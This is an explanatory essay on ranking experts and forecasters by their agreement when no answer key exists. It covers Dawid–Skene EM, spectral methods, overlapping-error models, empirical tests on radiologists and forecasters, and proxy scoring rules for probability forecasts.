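We start by treating the majority as right on all 100 questions. Ana is in the majority on 89 of them, Ben on 85 and Chloe on 77, so their estimated error rates are 11%, 15% and 23%. Their odds of being right on a given question are 0.89/0.11 = 8.1 for Ana, 5.7 for Ben and 3.3 for Chloe.

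Now we reconsider the answers. On the eleven questions where Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds that Ben and Chloe are right are 5.7 × 3.3 / 8.1, or about 2.3 to 1. That is a probability of 70%, whereas we had first assumed they were certain to be right. We calculate the other rows of the table in the same way.

Finally we score the experts again. Ana gets 99.4% of a point for each of the 51 unanimous questions, 29.9% of a point for each of the eleven on which she was alone, and so on:

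51 × 0.994 + 11 × 0.299 + 15 × 0.827 + 23 × 0.932 = 87.8

Her estimated competence is now 87.8%, while Ben's has fallen from 85% to 82.4% and Chloe's from 77% to 72.4%. After five rounds the three estimates are 88.6%, 81.0% and 70.4%, and further rounds bring them gradually closer to 90%, 80% and 70%, which the three-expert formula gives directly. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure", and it does converge slowly in this example.

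The full model improves on the three-expert formula by letting an expert's accuracy depend on the correct answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) gives its general form. Each expert has an error matrix, whose entry in row k and column m is the probability that the expert chooses category m when the true category is k. The model also estimates how common each category is. With three experts and yes-or-no questions, there are seven unknowns (two error rates for each expert and how often the correct answer is yes). Three votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so there are also seven independent frequencies from which to estimate the unknowns.

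Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the readings of five dentists who looked for tooth decay on X-rays. Four of the dentists recognised 90–99% of healthy teeth but only 41–71% of decayed ones. The fifth recognised 69% of healthy teeth and 91% of decayed ones. The fifth dentist was the only one to see decay on 789 teeth, and so would look like an outlier in a ranking by simple agreement. The error matrices suggest that this dentist was about as good as the best of the others at telling decayed teeth from healthy ones, but reported decay on weaker evidence. A clinic could, for example, have the fifth dentist screen patients and one of the others confirm the findings.

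### What can go wrong with it

Each round of EM makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but it may not find the best solution, because the likelihood can have several peaks and the algorithm climbs the one nearest its starting point. If we start the example above from the minority's answers, it settles on competences of 10%, 20% and 30%. If we start by assuming that everyone is right half the time, every answer remains equally probable and the estimates never change.

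These two failures are easy to notice, but starting EM from the majority vote can do less obvious harm if the majority is wrong on many questions. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers of mixed quality, a third of which aimed at a target of their own, unrelated to the truth. When EM started from the majority vote, it sometimes settled on a solution with low accuracy. It is sensible to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, although this doesn't settle the choice between mirror-image solutions.

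The other common problem is too little data. In Dawid and Skene's best-known example, five anaesthetists assigned 45 patients to one of four health categories before surgery. Each anaesthetist's error matrix contains twelve free numbers, so the model estimates sixty error rates from 45 patients. The rarest category holds about 7% of the patients, or roughly three people, and the model can estimate the anaesthetists' accuracy in that category only from those three.

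With so few cases, EM often returns error rates of exactly zero, which is implausible for any human judge. It also makes the inferred answers look too certain. When Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to these patients using only the best set of error rates, one patient had a 98% chance of belonging to the second category, but the chance fell to 62% when they averaged over all the plausible sets.

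They recommend the second approach, which is Bayesian and starts from a mild prior belief about the experts. By default, their software begins roughly as if each expert had already rated eight cases in every category and been right about 60% of them. This keeps a few real cases from pushing an estimate to zero or one. The prior also favours the solution in which the experts do better than chance, but this preference comes from the software's settings, not from the data.

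### Ranking by covariance

Parisi and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't depend on a good first guess. Their method ranks experts on yes-or-no questions by balanced accuracy, the average of an expert's accuracy on cases where the answer is yes and on cases where it is no. The radiologist from the opening section has a balanced accuracy of 80% however many of her patients have cancer.

The method starts from covariance instead of agreement. It scores each yes as +1 and each no as −1. The covariance of two experts is the average product of their answers minus the product of their average answers. The subtraction removes agreement that arises only because both experts usually say no. Two people who each say no at random 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions, but their covariance is zero.

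If mistakes are conditionally independent, the covariance of experts i and j is

(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

where π is balanced accuracy and b is the share of cases where the answer is yes minus the share where it is no. Apart from the first factor, this is the three-expert identity with balanced accuracy in place of competence. Batchelder and Romney had derived an equivalent formula in 1988, as a way to handle informants who differ in how readily they say yes.

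Each entry of the covariance table, except on the diagonal, is thus the product of a number for the row's expert, a number for the column's expert, and a factor shared by all pairs. A table whose entries all have this form is a matrix of rank one, and its leading eigenvector lists the experts' numbers, apart from their overall scale and sign. Sorting the experts by their entries in the eigenvector ranks them by balanced accuracy.

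The diagonal doesn't fit the pattern because it contains each expert's covariance with herself, so Parisi and colleagues replace it before they calculate the eigenvector. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which lets them find suitable diagonal values by solving linear equations. The calculation needs no starting guess and can't get stuck at a local maximum. Choosing the eigenvector's sign again means choosing between mirror images, which needs the same kind of assumption as before.

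The eigenvector gives the experts' ranking and the relative size of their advantages over chance, but not their accuracies, because the factor 1 − b² depends on how often the correct answer is yes, which is unknown. Balanced accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on questions where one correct answer in ten is yes produce the same covariances as 74%, 68% and 62% on questions where half are. A decision maker who knows roughly how common yes is, as a hospital may know from national cancer statistics, can convert the eigenvector's entries into accuracies.

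This ranking can still be better than one based on average agreement, because the eigenvector gives more weight to agreement with reliable colleagues and counts agreement with someone worse than chance as evidence against an expert. In the previous section's pool with Ed, the eigenvector would rank Ana above Ben if the agreement rates were known exactly.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers, with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%, on 600 cases. The classifier with the largest entry in the eigenvector was the most accurate in at least 80% of runs and among the five most accurate in more than 99%. Even knowing the correct answers to all 600 cases would not always identify the best classifier, because several were nearly as good.

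Their real tests used 33 machine-learning programs on 17 datasets from fields including medicine, engineering and finance. Here they mainly examined how well the eigenvector's entries worked as weights for combining the programs' votes, and as a starting point for EM. The results depended on how well each dataset fitted the assumptions:

- Where mistakes were nearly independent, the first factor accounted for over 80% of the covariance table. EM did about equally well from either starting point.
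- Where many programs were barely better than chance, the first two factors accounted for about 51% and 15%. In three of these datasets EM did poorly from the majority vote, and starting from the eigenvector avoided the problem.
- Where cases formed tight clusters, many programs made identical mistakes and the independence assumption failed.

In all 17 datasets, EM started from the eigenvector had a median accuracy at least as high as EM started from the majority vote. This is good evidence for using the spectral method to start Dawid and Skene's algorithm, but weaker evidence about the ranking, because weights can combine votes well without being in exactly the right order. *StackingNet* (2026) applies the spectral method to AI foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to estimate their reliability without an answer key.

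### Estimating accuracy when mistakes overlap

All the methods so far assume conditional independence. Platanios and colleagues try to do without it. Let eᵢ be the error rate of classifier i, and eᵢⱼ the share of questions that i and j both get wrong. Then, with no assumption about independence,

aᵢⱼ = 1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2eᵢⱼ

If Ana and Ben have error rates of 10% and 20% and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 2% of questions and they agree on 74%. If their error rates stay the same but both are wrong on 8% of questions, they agree on 86%. The three-expert formula would then overestimate their accuracy because of the extra agreement.

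There is a similar equation for every group of two or more classifiers, based on how often the whole group agrees. But there are always more unknowns than equations. Four classifiers give eleven equations, while there are fifteen unknown rates: four individual error rates, and eleven for the groups that might all be wrong together. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit the data. Platanios and colleagues choose the one in which the joint error rates are closest to what independence would predict, with every individual error rate below 50%. In symbols, they minimise the sum, over all groups A, of

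(e_A − product of the members' error rates)²

while requiring the solution to reproduce all the observed agreement rates.

Their first test used parts of NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a system that reads web pages and sorts phrases into categories such as "river" or "beverage". Four classifiers judged about 20,000 phrases in each of fifteen categories. The classifiers' errors were far from independent, even though each classifier relied on different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that occur near it. On average, the rates of joint error differed from the rates predicted under independence by about eight times the predicted rate.

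The three-expert formula, applied to three of the classifiers, missed the true error rates by 2.82 percentage points on average. That is a sizeable miss in the several categories where the true rates were below 10%, and some estimates were negative or above 50%. The method that allows for overlapping mistakes, applied to all four classifiers, missed by 0.49 points on average and ranked the classifiers correctly in all fifteen categories. Platanios and colleagues attribute the improvement to dropping the independence assumption, but adding the fourth classifier may also have helped. With only fifty phrases per category, the average error was still just 0.82 points.

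In a harder second test, eight people read a chapter of a *Harry Potter* novel in a brain scanner, and classifiers matched each stretch of brain activity to one of two passages. Each of eleven brain regions had 924 test cases. The estimates differed from the true error rates by an average of 10.97 percentage points with four classifiers and 4.36 with eight classifiers.

Platanios and colleagues also tried two maximum-likelihood versions of their approach, which were much less dependable. With eight classifiers on the brain data, their estimates were off by 28 and 32 points. The likelihoods in both versions have many local peaks, as Dawid and Skene's does, and the researchers suspect that their software got stuck on some of them.

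The agreement-rates method relaxes the independence assumption but does not remove it. It chooses the explanation with the least overlap in mistakes among all those that fit, and nothing in the data shows that this explanation is true. If three experts copy each other and always agree, the explanation with the least overlap is that none of them ever makes a mistake. The method therefore works best when mistakes overlap moderately and the pool is diverse enough for some of the overlap to show up in the agreement rates.

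### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumptions | What it estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-expert formula | Independent mistakes; equal accuracy on yes and no | Each expert's competence | Needs hundreds of questions |
| Cultural consensus theory | Independent mistakes; even guessing; equally hard questions | The share of answers each person knows, then the answer key | Needs a larger pool to be precise |
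| Dawid–Skene model | Independent mistakes; a reasonable starting point | Each expert's error rates for every category, and how common each category is | Can settle on a wrong solution; needs many cases per category |
| Spectral method | Independent mistakes; yes-or-no questions | The order of balanced accuracy | Needs the frequency of yes to give actual accuracies |
| Agreement-rates method of Platanios and colleagues | As little overlap in mistakes as the data allow; everyone better than chance | Individual and joint error rates | Unknowns double with each added expert |

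In most applications, computing time matters only for the last of these. Eight experts have 255 individual and joint error rates, and twenty have over a million. Platanios and colleagues found that they could use only the pairwise agreement rates and approximate the rest with almost no loss of accuracy. On the NELL data, the average error rose from 0.49 to 0.52 points and the program ran three times faster. On the brain data, the error rose from 4.36 to 4.40 points and the program ran eight times faster.

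When the assumptions hold, the simpler methods perform almost as well as maximum likelihood. Batchelder and Romney divided 40 of the 41 students into ten groups of four and compared their pairwise method with maximum likelihood. The two sets of competence estimates correlated at 0.91, and in seven of the ten groups both methods inferred the same answers to all 40 questions. In one group the inferred answers differed on nine questions, because maximum likelihood gave quite different competence estimates for the four students. That group was also one of two in which a single factor explained the pairwise rates poorly.

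A large disagreement between methods is therefore a warning that the model may not fit. For a small pool such as the foundation's five forecasters, the pairwise estimates and the one-factor check are a sensible place to start, and forty questions are too few to support anything much more detailed. A hospital with thousands of mammograms has enough data to estimate error matrices, which are worth having because a missed cancer and a false alarm have very different consequences.

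## How well does agreement pick out accurate people?

Real experts share training and information, and some questions mislead many of them at once, so the assumptions behind these methods never hold exactly. To find out how much this matters, researchers have ranked people by agreement on questions with known answers and compared the ranking with each person's accuracy.

Kurvers and colleagues tested average pairwise agreement on four existing datasets. In each of them, everyone had answered the same yes-or-no or two-option questions:

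| People | Questions | Source of the correct answers | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms, 27 of them from women with cancer | Follow-up of the women | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions, 27 of them melanomas | Laboratory examination of the tissue | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical questions | Later events | 0.84 |
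| 99 students | 1,000 pairs of US cities (which has more inhabitants?) | Census figures | 0.84 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking people by agreement gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. For the doctors, accuracy means balanced accuracy. The forecasters took part in the first year of the Good Judgment Project and answered questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They gave probabilities, which the researchers converted to yes if above 50% and no if below.

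The radiologists' correlation is clearly the weakest. One likely reason is that agreement counts every mammogram equally, while balanced accuracy gives the 27 women with cancer as much total weight as the 128 without. A radiologist who is unusually good at spotting tumours therefore gains a lot of balanced accuracy but very little agreement. Chance also plays a part, because with only 27 cancers, a doctor's measured accuracy can easily be four percentage points too high or too low. But the dermatologists also had only 27 melanomas to find, so chance can explain the difference only if the radiologists were closer to each other in skill than the dermatologists were.

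Luck hardly affects any student's score over 1,000 questions, so if the students' mistakes had been independent, agreement would have ranked them almost perfectly. The result probably fell short of 1 because some pairs of cities misled many students at once.

### Predicting accuracy on new questions

These correlations are somewhat inflated because agreement and accuracy are measured on the same questions. A lucky guess about Serbia raises a forecaster's accuracy and, if most people got that question right, also raises their agreement with the others. A decision maker needs to know how well people will do on questions that weren't used to rank them.

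Kurvers and colleagues therefore split each dataset in two. They chose up to 60 questions at random, ranked everyone by average agreement on those questions, and selected the top 50%, 25% or 5%. Then they measured how accurate the selected people were on other questions, which were 95 mammograms, 48 skin lesions, 34 forecasts or 940 pairs of cities, depending on the dataset. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each number of questions and averaged the results.

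In all four datasets, the selected people did substantially better than average, even when the researchers used few questions and kept half the pool. Using more questions or keeping fewer people raised the accuracy of those selected. The procedure also identified people who did worse than average, and it worked in pools as small as three. The researchers concluded that 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify high and low performers reliably.

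### Are 20 to 30 questions enough?

In the pool of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, we needed about 420 questions for a 95% chance of ranking Ana above Ben by agreement, and about 30 for ranking her above Dev. Under a stricter rule of thumb, we trust a difference between two estimated rates, a and b, only if it is at least two standard errors wide, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the difference. For that we need about

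n = 4 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

questions. With pseudo-competences of 0.730 for Ana, 0.700 for Ben and 0.580 for Dev, separating Ana from Dev takes 4 × (0.197 + 0.244) / 0.15², or about 80 questions. Separating Ana from Ben takes about 1,800, because the gap between them is one fifth as wide and the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the gap.

The formula treats the two rates as independent, as if Ana and Ben had answered separate sets of questions. When they answer the same questions, much of the luck affects both and cancels out, which reduces the figures to about 40 and 620. The rest of the difference from 30 and 420 comes from the stricter rule, since a 95% chance of the right order requires only about 1.6 standard errors.

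With 25 questions, Ana would rank above Dev about 94% of the time but above Ben only about 65% of the time, which isn't much better than chance.

Kurvers and colleagues could use so few questions because they were selecting groups of people, which is much easier than ranking individuals. If we want the better half of a panel, we lose almost nothing by confusing two members of nearly equal skill, which is the most common mistake. Confusing a very good member with a very bad one would matter much more, but it rarely happens. The remaining errors partly cancel when we average over everyone selected.

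To put numbers on this, imagine a pool of 100 experts whose mistakes are independent and whose competences follow a bell curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of seven points. Nearly all of them are then right between 56% and 84% of the time. The majority of such a large pool is almost never wrong, so ranking people by agreement is nearly as good as marking their answers with the key. The results would be roughly as follows:

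| Questions | Pairs of experts in the right order | Advantage of the top quarter over the average expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 3.9 points |
| 25 | 71% | 5.4 points |
| 60 | 78% | 6.8 points |
| 240 | 87% | 8.2 points |
| Unlimited | 100% | 8.9 points |

With 25 questions, selecting the top quarter of experts by agreement gives three fifths of the advantage we would get by selecting them with perfect knowledge of their accuracy. Nearly three in ten pairs of experts are still ranked in the wrong order. About 18% of the selected experts would be below average, so although the group is a good choice, we should be careful about praising any particular member.

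An answer key would remove little of this uncertainty. *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* compared pairs of people by their true scores on a random half of 30 general-knowledge questions. The higher scorer on that half also scored higher on the other half only 79% of the time.

Using 20 to 30 decisions is therefore reasonable for a hospital that wants to invite the better half of a large panel of radiologists, but that is far too few for paying people by rank. Small pools need more questions than the table suggests because their majorities are wrong more often. The published results are also averages over 1,000 random draws, while a decision maker gets only one draw, which may give a worse result than the average.

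### Selecting groups of three

A hospital may want a panel of three doctors who vote rather than a single best doctor. If the three are equally competent and make independent mistakes, we can calculate how often any two of them agree and how often their majority is right. At a competence of 0.60, any two agree on 52% of cases, and the majority is right on 64.8%. At 0.95, these figures rise to 90.5% and 99.3%. Groups whose members agree more often should therefore make better decisions.

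Kurvers and colleagues drew 100 random groups of three from each of four datasets. In all four, the groups whose members agreed more with each other had more accurate majority votes, mainly because their members were more accurate individually. The same was true of groups of nine. The researchers then selected groups by agreement on one set of cases and tested them on another, where they again did better than the average group.

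Despite this finding, the common advice to build groups from people who think differently is sound if those people make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote whoever is wrong. But people also disagree because some make more mistakes than others, and in these four datasets that was the main reason for low agreement. Kurvers and colleagues claim only that some kinds of diversity harm a group.

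Selecting a group by how often its own members agree can favour people who make the same mistakes. Three radiologists who overlook the same kind of tumour will agree with each other on every case where it occurs. Choosing the three people who agree most often with the whole pool is probably safer, since the other members may not overlook that kind of tumour.

### Tests on rankings and X-rays

In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked 70 students to put eight lists of items in order. Six lists tested general knowledge, such as the order of US presidents or the size of countries. For the other two, the students predicted the final 2010 standings of the 32 teams in the National Football League (NFL) and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*.

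Their statistical model assumes that everyone perceives the same underlying positions of the items along a line, but with different amounts of random error. Someone with small errors will nearly always reproduce the shared order, while someone with large errors will often swap neighbouring items and sometimes distant ones. The model estimates the shared order and each person's typical error together, from the students' lists alone. People whose lists are close to the shared order get small error estimates, so this model, too, measures skill by agreement.

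The students also rated their own knowledge from 1 to 5 before each task, and their confidence in their answer afterwards. The researchers compared all three measures with the number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to put each list in the correct order. Higher numbers in the table below mean better predictions of accuracy.

| Task | Self-rating before | Confidence afterwards | Estimate from the model |
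|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| US holidays | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Countries by area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Constitutional amendments | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| US cities by population | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| NFL standings | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| *Survivor* | – | – | 0.40 |

The model did better than the students' own ratings on every task. For *Survivor*, the ratings were useless because all but one of the students gave themselves the lowest possible mark, yet the model's estimates still showed some differences between them. Lee and colleagues checked whether the model's advantage came partly from using a continuous scale when the students had only five options. When they sorted the model's estimates into five groups, the correlations hardly changed.

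One list per person is enough, even though the earlier calculation required hundreds of questions, because each list contains many comparisons between pairs of items. A list of ten items contains 45, and the NFL list contains 496. These comparisons are not independent, so a list of ten provides less information than 45 separate questions, but far more than a single question.

The model estimated each student's error from the same list that the researchers then used to measure accuracy. The correlations therefore measure how well agreement identifies good answers, not whether the same student will do well next time. That may be enough for a foundation that needs the best available answer to one large question, but a hospital that wants to hire someone needs evidence from new cases, such as Kurvers and colleagues collected.

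Lee and colleagues add that their estimates show who is more accurate but not how accurate anyone is, since the relation between estimated error and true accuracy differed between tasks. They also warn that the model is unlikely to work if most people share a false belief. Such a belief might explain the weak result for world cities. Task difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the students also found it hard to rank countries by area, yet the correlation for that task was 0.92.

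Weller and Mann (1997) tested Romney and colleagues' consensus model in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory* by applying it to readings of elbow X-rays and comparing the results with follow-up data on the patients. When the raters were highly competent, the model accurately estimated both their competence and the correct diagnoses. It did so even when raters were better at recognising one of the two answers than the other, which violates the model's assumption that they recognise both equally well.

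### The dispute over consensus and expertise

Psychologists debated whether agreement is a sign of expertise long before these tests. In *Expert judgment* (1974), Hillel Einhorn treated agreement between experts as a necessary condition of expertise. If a question has one correct answer, everyone who knows it must give the same answer, so people who keep contradicting each other can't all be experts.

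For yes-or-no questions, we can make this argument exact without assuming that mistakes are independent. Whenever two experts disagree, one of them is wrong. If they agree on 60% of questions, they make at least 40 mistakes between them per 100 questions, so their average competence is at most 80%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum competence, so it is at most evidence of accuracy.

Einhorn's 1972 research included a case in which agreement could not have meant accuracy. Pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, so even perfect agreement on severity would not have helped a hospital predict survival. A statistical formula that combined the features the pathologists had recorded did predict survival, which suggests that they knew what to look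 for but were poor at combining the features into one judgement.

He also distinguished two kinds of agreement. Experts agree "in fact" if they reach the same decisions, and "in principle" if they also agree about which information matters and how much weight to give it. Two auditors agree only in fact if one rejects a company's accounts because of missing invoices and the other rejects them because she distrusts the managers. Kurvers and colleagues note that they measured only agreement in fact. The formulas for ranking experts require only this kind. Agreement in principle could even be a bad sign, since people who use the same method may also make the same mistakes.

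The question mattered a great deal in accounting because researchers often can't tell whether an auditor's judgement was correct. Alison Ashton examined it in 1985 in *Does consensus imply accuracy in accounting studies of decision making?*, and researchers continued to use consensus as a measure of performance. For example, *Auditor analytical review judgement* (2003) describes British auditors' performance as only moderate, partly because the auditors didn't agree with each other very much.

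Weiss and Shanteau objected in 2004 that people may agree on poor answers. They preferred their own index, which is calculated from one person's judgements alone. It divides how much the person's answers vary between different cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated. A good judge should distinguish between patients who differ, and should give the same patient the same diagnosis twice. The index works for a single expert, whereas agreement can't rank even two. But it has a weakness similar to the one they found in consensus, because someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature will get a high score.

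Five years later, Weiss put both measures to the test. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, asked 20 students to add and multiply two- and three-digit numbers in their heads, after seeing each problem for only a few seconds. They also asked 12 experienced golfers to hit 42 putts each towards a target from nine starting points. To measure consensus, they calculated how far each person's answers were from the group's average answer, or how far each golfer's putts were from the average distance that the group hit the ball. Then they compared the resulting rankings with rankings based on true errors:

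| Task | Rank correlation of consensus with accuracy | Rank correlation of the index with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Golf putting | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Consensus did better on both tasks. In arithmetic it did nearly as well as could be expected, because even rankings based on the true errors correlated at only 0.78 when one averaged the errors and the other averaged their squares. The golfers' result did not require anyone to be especially precise. Only four of their roughly 500 putts stopped on the target, but they missed in different directions, so the average distance was still a good standard.

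These samples are small, and each person's answers count towards the average that serves as the standard, which slightly favours consensus. Wild answers also distorted the average. On one set of additions, a student whose answers were typically off by less than four was more than 120 away from the group's average. The median would have been a safer standard. Even so, Weiss and colleagues accept that consensus can be an effective substitute for correct answers when people do the task reasonably well.

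The 2004 objection still applies to that condition, as an experiment with auditors illustrates. Davis (2000), in *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, asked auditors to estimate how often accounting errors occur in three industries. In manufacturing, auditors who were closer to the consensus were more accurate, whatever their experience. In natural resources, this was true only of auditors with more than a year of experience in that industry, and in banking, only of those with more than three years.

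The newcomers to these two industries seem to have based their guesses on the error rates they knew from manufacturing, so they agreed on the same wrong answers. A firm that ranked its new bank auditors by agreement would have rated highest those who relied most on what they knew about factories.

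## Does it work for forecasts given as probabilities?

Most of the rankings so far count how often two answers match. Forecasters usually give probabilities, which hardly ever match exactly, so Kurvers and colleagues rounded them to yes or no before counting agreements. Rounding treats a forecast of 51% like one of 99%, although the second forecaster risks a much larger error. Atanasov and Himmelstein left this measure out of their analysis because it throws away so much information. A proxy score avoids the problem by measuring how far each probability is from the crowd's forecast.

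### Scoring a forecast against the crowd

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. For a forecast f it is

(f − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Some researchers double these numbers, which doesn't affect the ranking.

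If the true chance of the event is θ, the expected Brier score works out as

(f − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)

The second term is the same for every forecaster. The first is zero only for a forecaster who reports θ, so reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call such a score proper. If θ is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25.

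Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with the crowd's forecast c. Apart from a change of sign that makes higher scores better in their version, their quadratic proxy score is

(f − c)²

A forecaster who says 0.7 when the crowd says 0.8 gets 0.01, and she gets it as soon as the forecasts are in.

If c is the plain average of everyone's forecasts, this is the probability version of average pairwise agreement. A forecaster's average squared distance from each of the others depends only on her distance from the mean and on the spread of all the forecasts, which is the same for everyone. The two measures therefore rank people who answered the same questions in the same order. Leaving the forecaster's own number out of the mean doesn't change the ranking, because it increases everybody's distance by the same factor.

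The crowd's forecast is partly a matter of chance, since it depends on who takes part and what they happen to have read. Suppose that on questions with a true chance of θ, the crowd's forecast is m on average. The expected proxy score is then

(f − m)² + the variance of the crowd's forecast

The best possible report is now m instead of θ, so the proxy score is proper exactly when m equals θ for every value of θ. Witkowski and colleagues prove this and call such a crowd forecast unbiased. An unbiased crowd can be wrong on every question, as long as it is too high about as much as it is too low. The outcome o is also unbiased, since it averages 0.7 for events with a true chance of 0.7. The Brier score is therefore a special case of the proxy score.

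The crowd's errors have to cancel at each level of θ, not only overall. A crowd that says 0.7 when the true chance is 0.9, and 0.3 when it is 0.1, has an average error of zero. But it is too cautious both times, so a forecaster who is equally cautious scores better against it than one who gives the true chance.

### When the crowd is too cautious

Take the event with a true chance of 0.9. One forecaster says 0.7, like the crowd, and another says 0.9. The second is right about the probability, yet the first has the better proxy score:

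| Score (lower is better) | Forecast of 0.7 | Forecast of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.130 | 0.090 |
| Proxy score with the crowd at 0.70 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Proxy score with the crowd at 0.84 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

The last row uses the extremized mean, which pushes the average forecast away from one half. If the average is c, the extremized mean is

c^α / (c^α + (1 − c)^α)

where α is at least 1. Witkowski and colleagues use α = 2, which squares the odds. An average of 0.7 means odds of about 2.3 to 1, and squaring them gives 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.84. This is still below 0.9, so the proxy score is not exactly proper. But any crowd forecast above 0.8, halfway between the two forecasters, puts them in the right order.

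Averages tend to be too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues explain this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private and then forecast the next toss. Someone who sees heads should forecast a 68% chance of another. If both see heads, their average forecast is 68%, but someone who knew both results would forecast 76%. An α of about 1.56 raises the average to 76%. If the two people had watched the same toss, 68% would be right and α should be 1.

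The right amount of extremizing thus depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which their average doesn't reveal. Too much extremizing is also harmful. If the true chance and the crowd's average were both 0.7, squaring the odds would favour a forecaster who says 0.9 over one who says 0.7. The value of 2 came from earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, where the outcomes were known, so using it for a new pool still relies on known outcomes from elsewhere. Surrogate scoring rules, a related method that estimates and corrects the crowd's bias, did slightly better than proxy scores in a comparison that Atanasov and Himmelstein review.

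### The test on Good Judgment Project data

Witkowski and colleagues tried the score on forecasts from the project's third year. Volunteers chose their own questions and could update their forecasts at any time, so the researchers kept only forecasts from the first week of each question. This left 426 forecasters and 98 questions, with an average of 58 forecasters per question.

They compared forecasters in pairs, using only questions that both had answered. Brier scores from different questions are hard to compare because the expected score of a correct probability depends on the event. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. There were 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, the researchers drew 30 questions at random and used the real outcomes to determine who had done better. Then they drew at most 30 other questions, scored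 the pair on those by either method, and checked whether the same person did better.

With 30 questions, the proxy score picked the same winner 65% of the time and real outcomes did so 71% of the time. Both figures understate how often the methods find the better forecaster, because luck also affects the 30 questions that decided the winner. Witkowski and colleagues corrected for this with the formula for two experts who agree. If 30 outcomes name the better forecaster with probability v, two separate sets of 30 name the same person with probability

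v² + (1 − v)² = 0.71

which gives v = 0.82. The same reasoning for the proxy score, with s as its probability of being right, gives

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.65

and so s = 0.73. The correction assumes that all pairs are equally hard to tell apart. Some pairs must be closer than others, which makes both probabilities a little too high, but the comparison between them should still be roughly right.

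Tossing a coin would give 0.5, so the proxy score's 0.73 beats chance by 23 points, and the 0.82 from real outcomes beats it by 32. The proxy score therefore provides about 70% of the advantage that real outcomes do. Witkowski and colleagues point out that 0.73 is about 89% of 0.82, but that comparison is flattering because it ignores what chance would give. The sample is also narrower than it looks, because as few as 21 people can form 210 pairs, and anyone who shares 60 questions with someone else must be an unusually active forecaster.

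With four questions or fewer, the proxy score did slightly better than scores based on real outcomes. From five questions on, it improved more slowly than they did and seemed to be levelling off at a lower point, which suggests that the extremized mean was somewhat biased.

The proxy score did better when the researchers calculated it on the same 30 questions that decided the winner. It then correctly identified the winner 71% of the time, as often as real outcomes from 30 other questions did. The foundation in the opening example wants to know whose forecasts to believe on questions it has already asked, so this figure is the relevant one. In a pool like this one, proxy scores would be about as informative as a track record of 30 resolved questions. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) use peer-based scores this way in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, giving better forecasters more weight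 on the questions at hand.

### Why a crowd can be a better yardstick than an outcome

An opinion can sometimes measure a forecaster's skill better than the outcome does, because a single outcome depends heavily on luck. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.5. In the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.49.

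A crowd's forecast favours the worse forecaster only if it is below 0.6, halfway between the two forecasters' probabilities. If the crowd is unbiased and its forecasts follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens only 16% of the time. The outcome, which is either 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.46. On questions like this one, we would need about 21 outcomes to compare the two forecasters as reliably as a single crowd forecast does.

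Adding questions removes the effect of luck but not of bias. If the crowd says 0.55 on average when the true chance is 0.7, it will usually favour the wrong forecaster, and more questions make this more certain. Judging forecasters against a slightly biased crowd should therefore work better than judging them against outcomes when there are few questions, and worse when there are many, which is the pattern Witkowski and colleagues found.

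The preprint *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* uses simulated forecasters to show that, under some conditions, the crowd's forecast is a more reliable guide to the best possible forecast than a single outcome is. It also tests intersubjective measures, which assess skill by comparing a person with peers and use no outcomes, in a study with 894 participants. These measures captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes did. This result is stronger than the Good Judgment Project's, where the crowd's advantage disappeared after four questions. The preprint's study may have had a less biased crowd, or questions whose outcomes depended more on luck.

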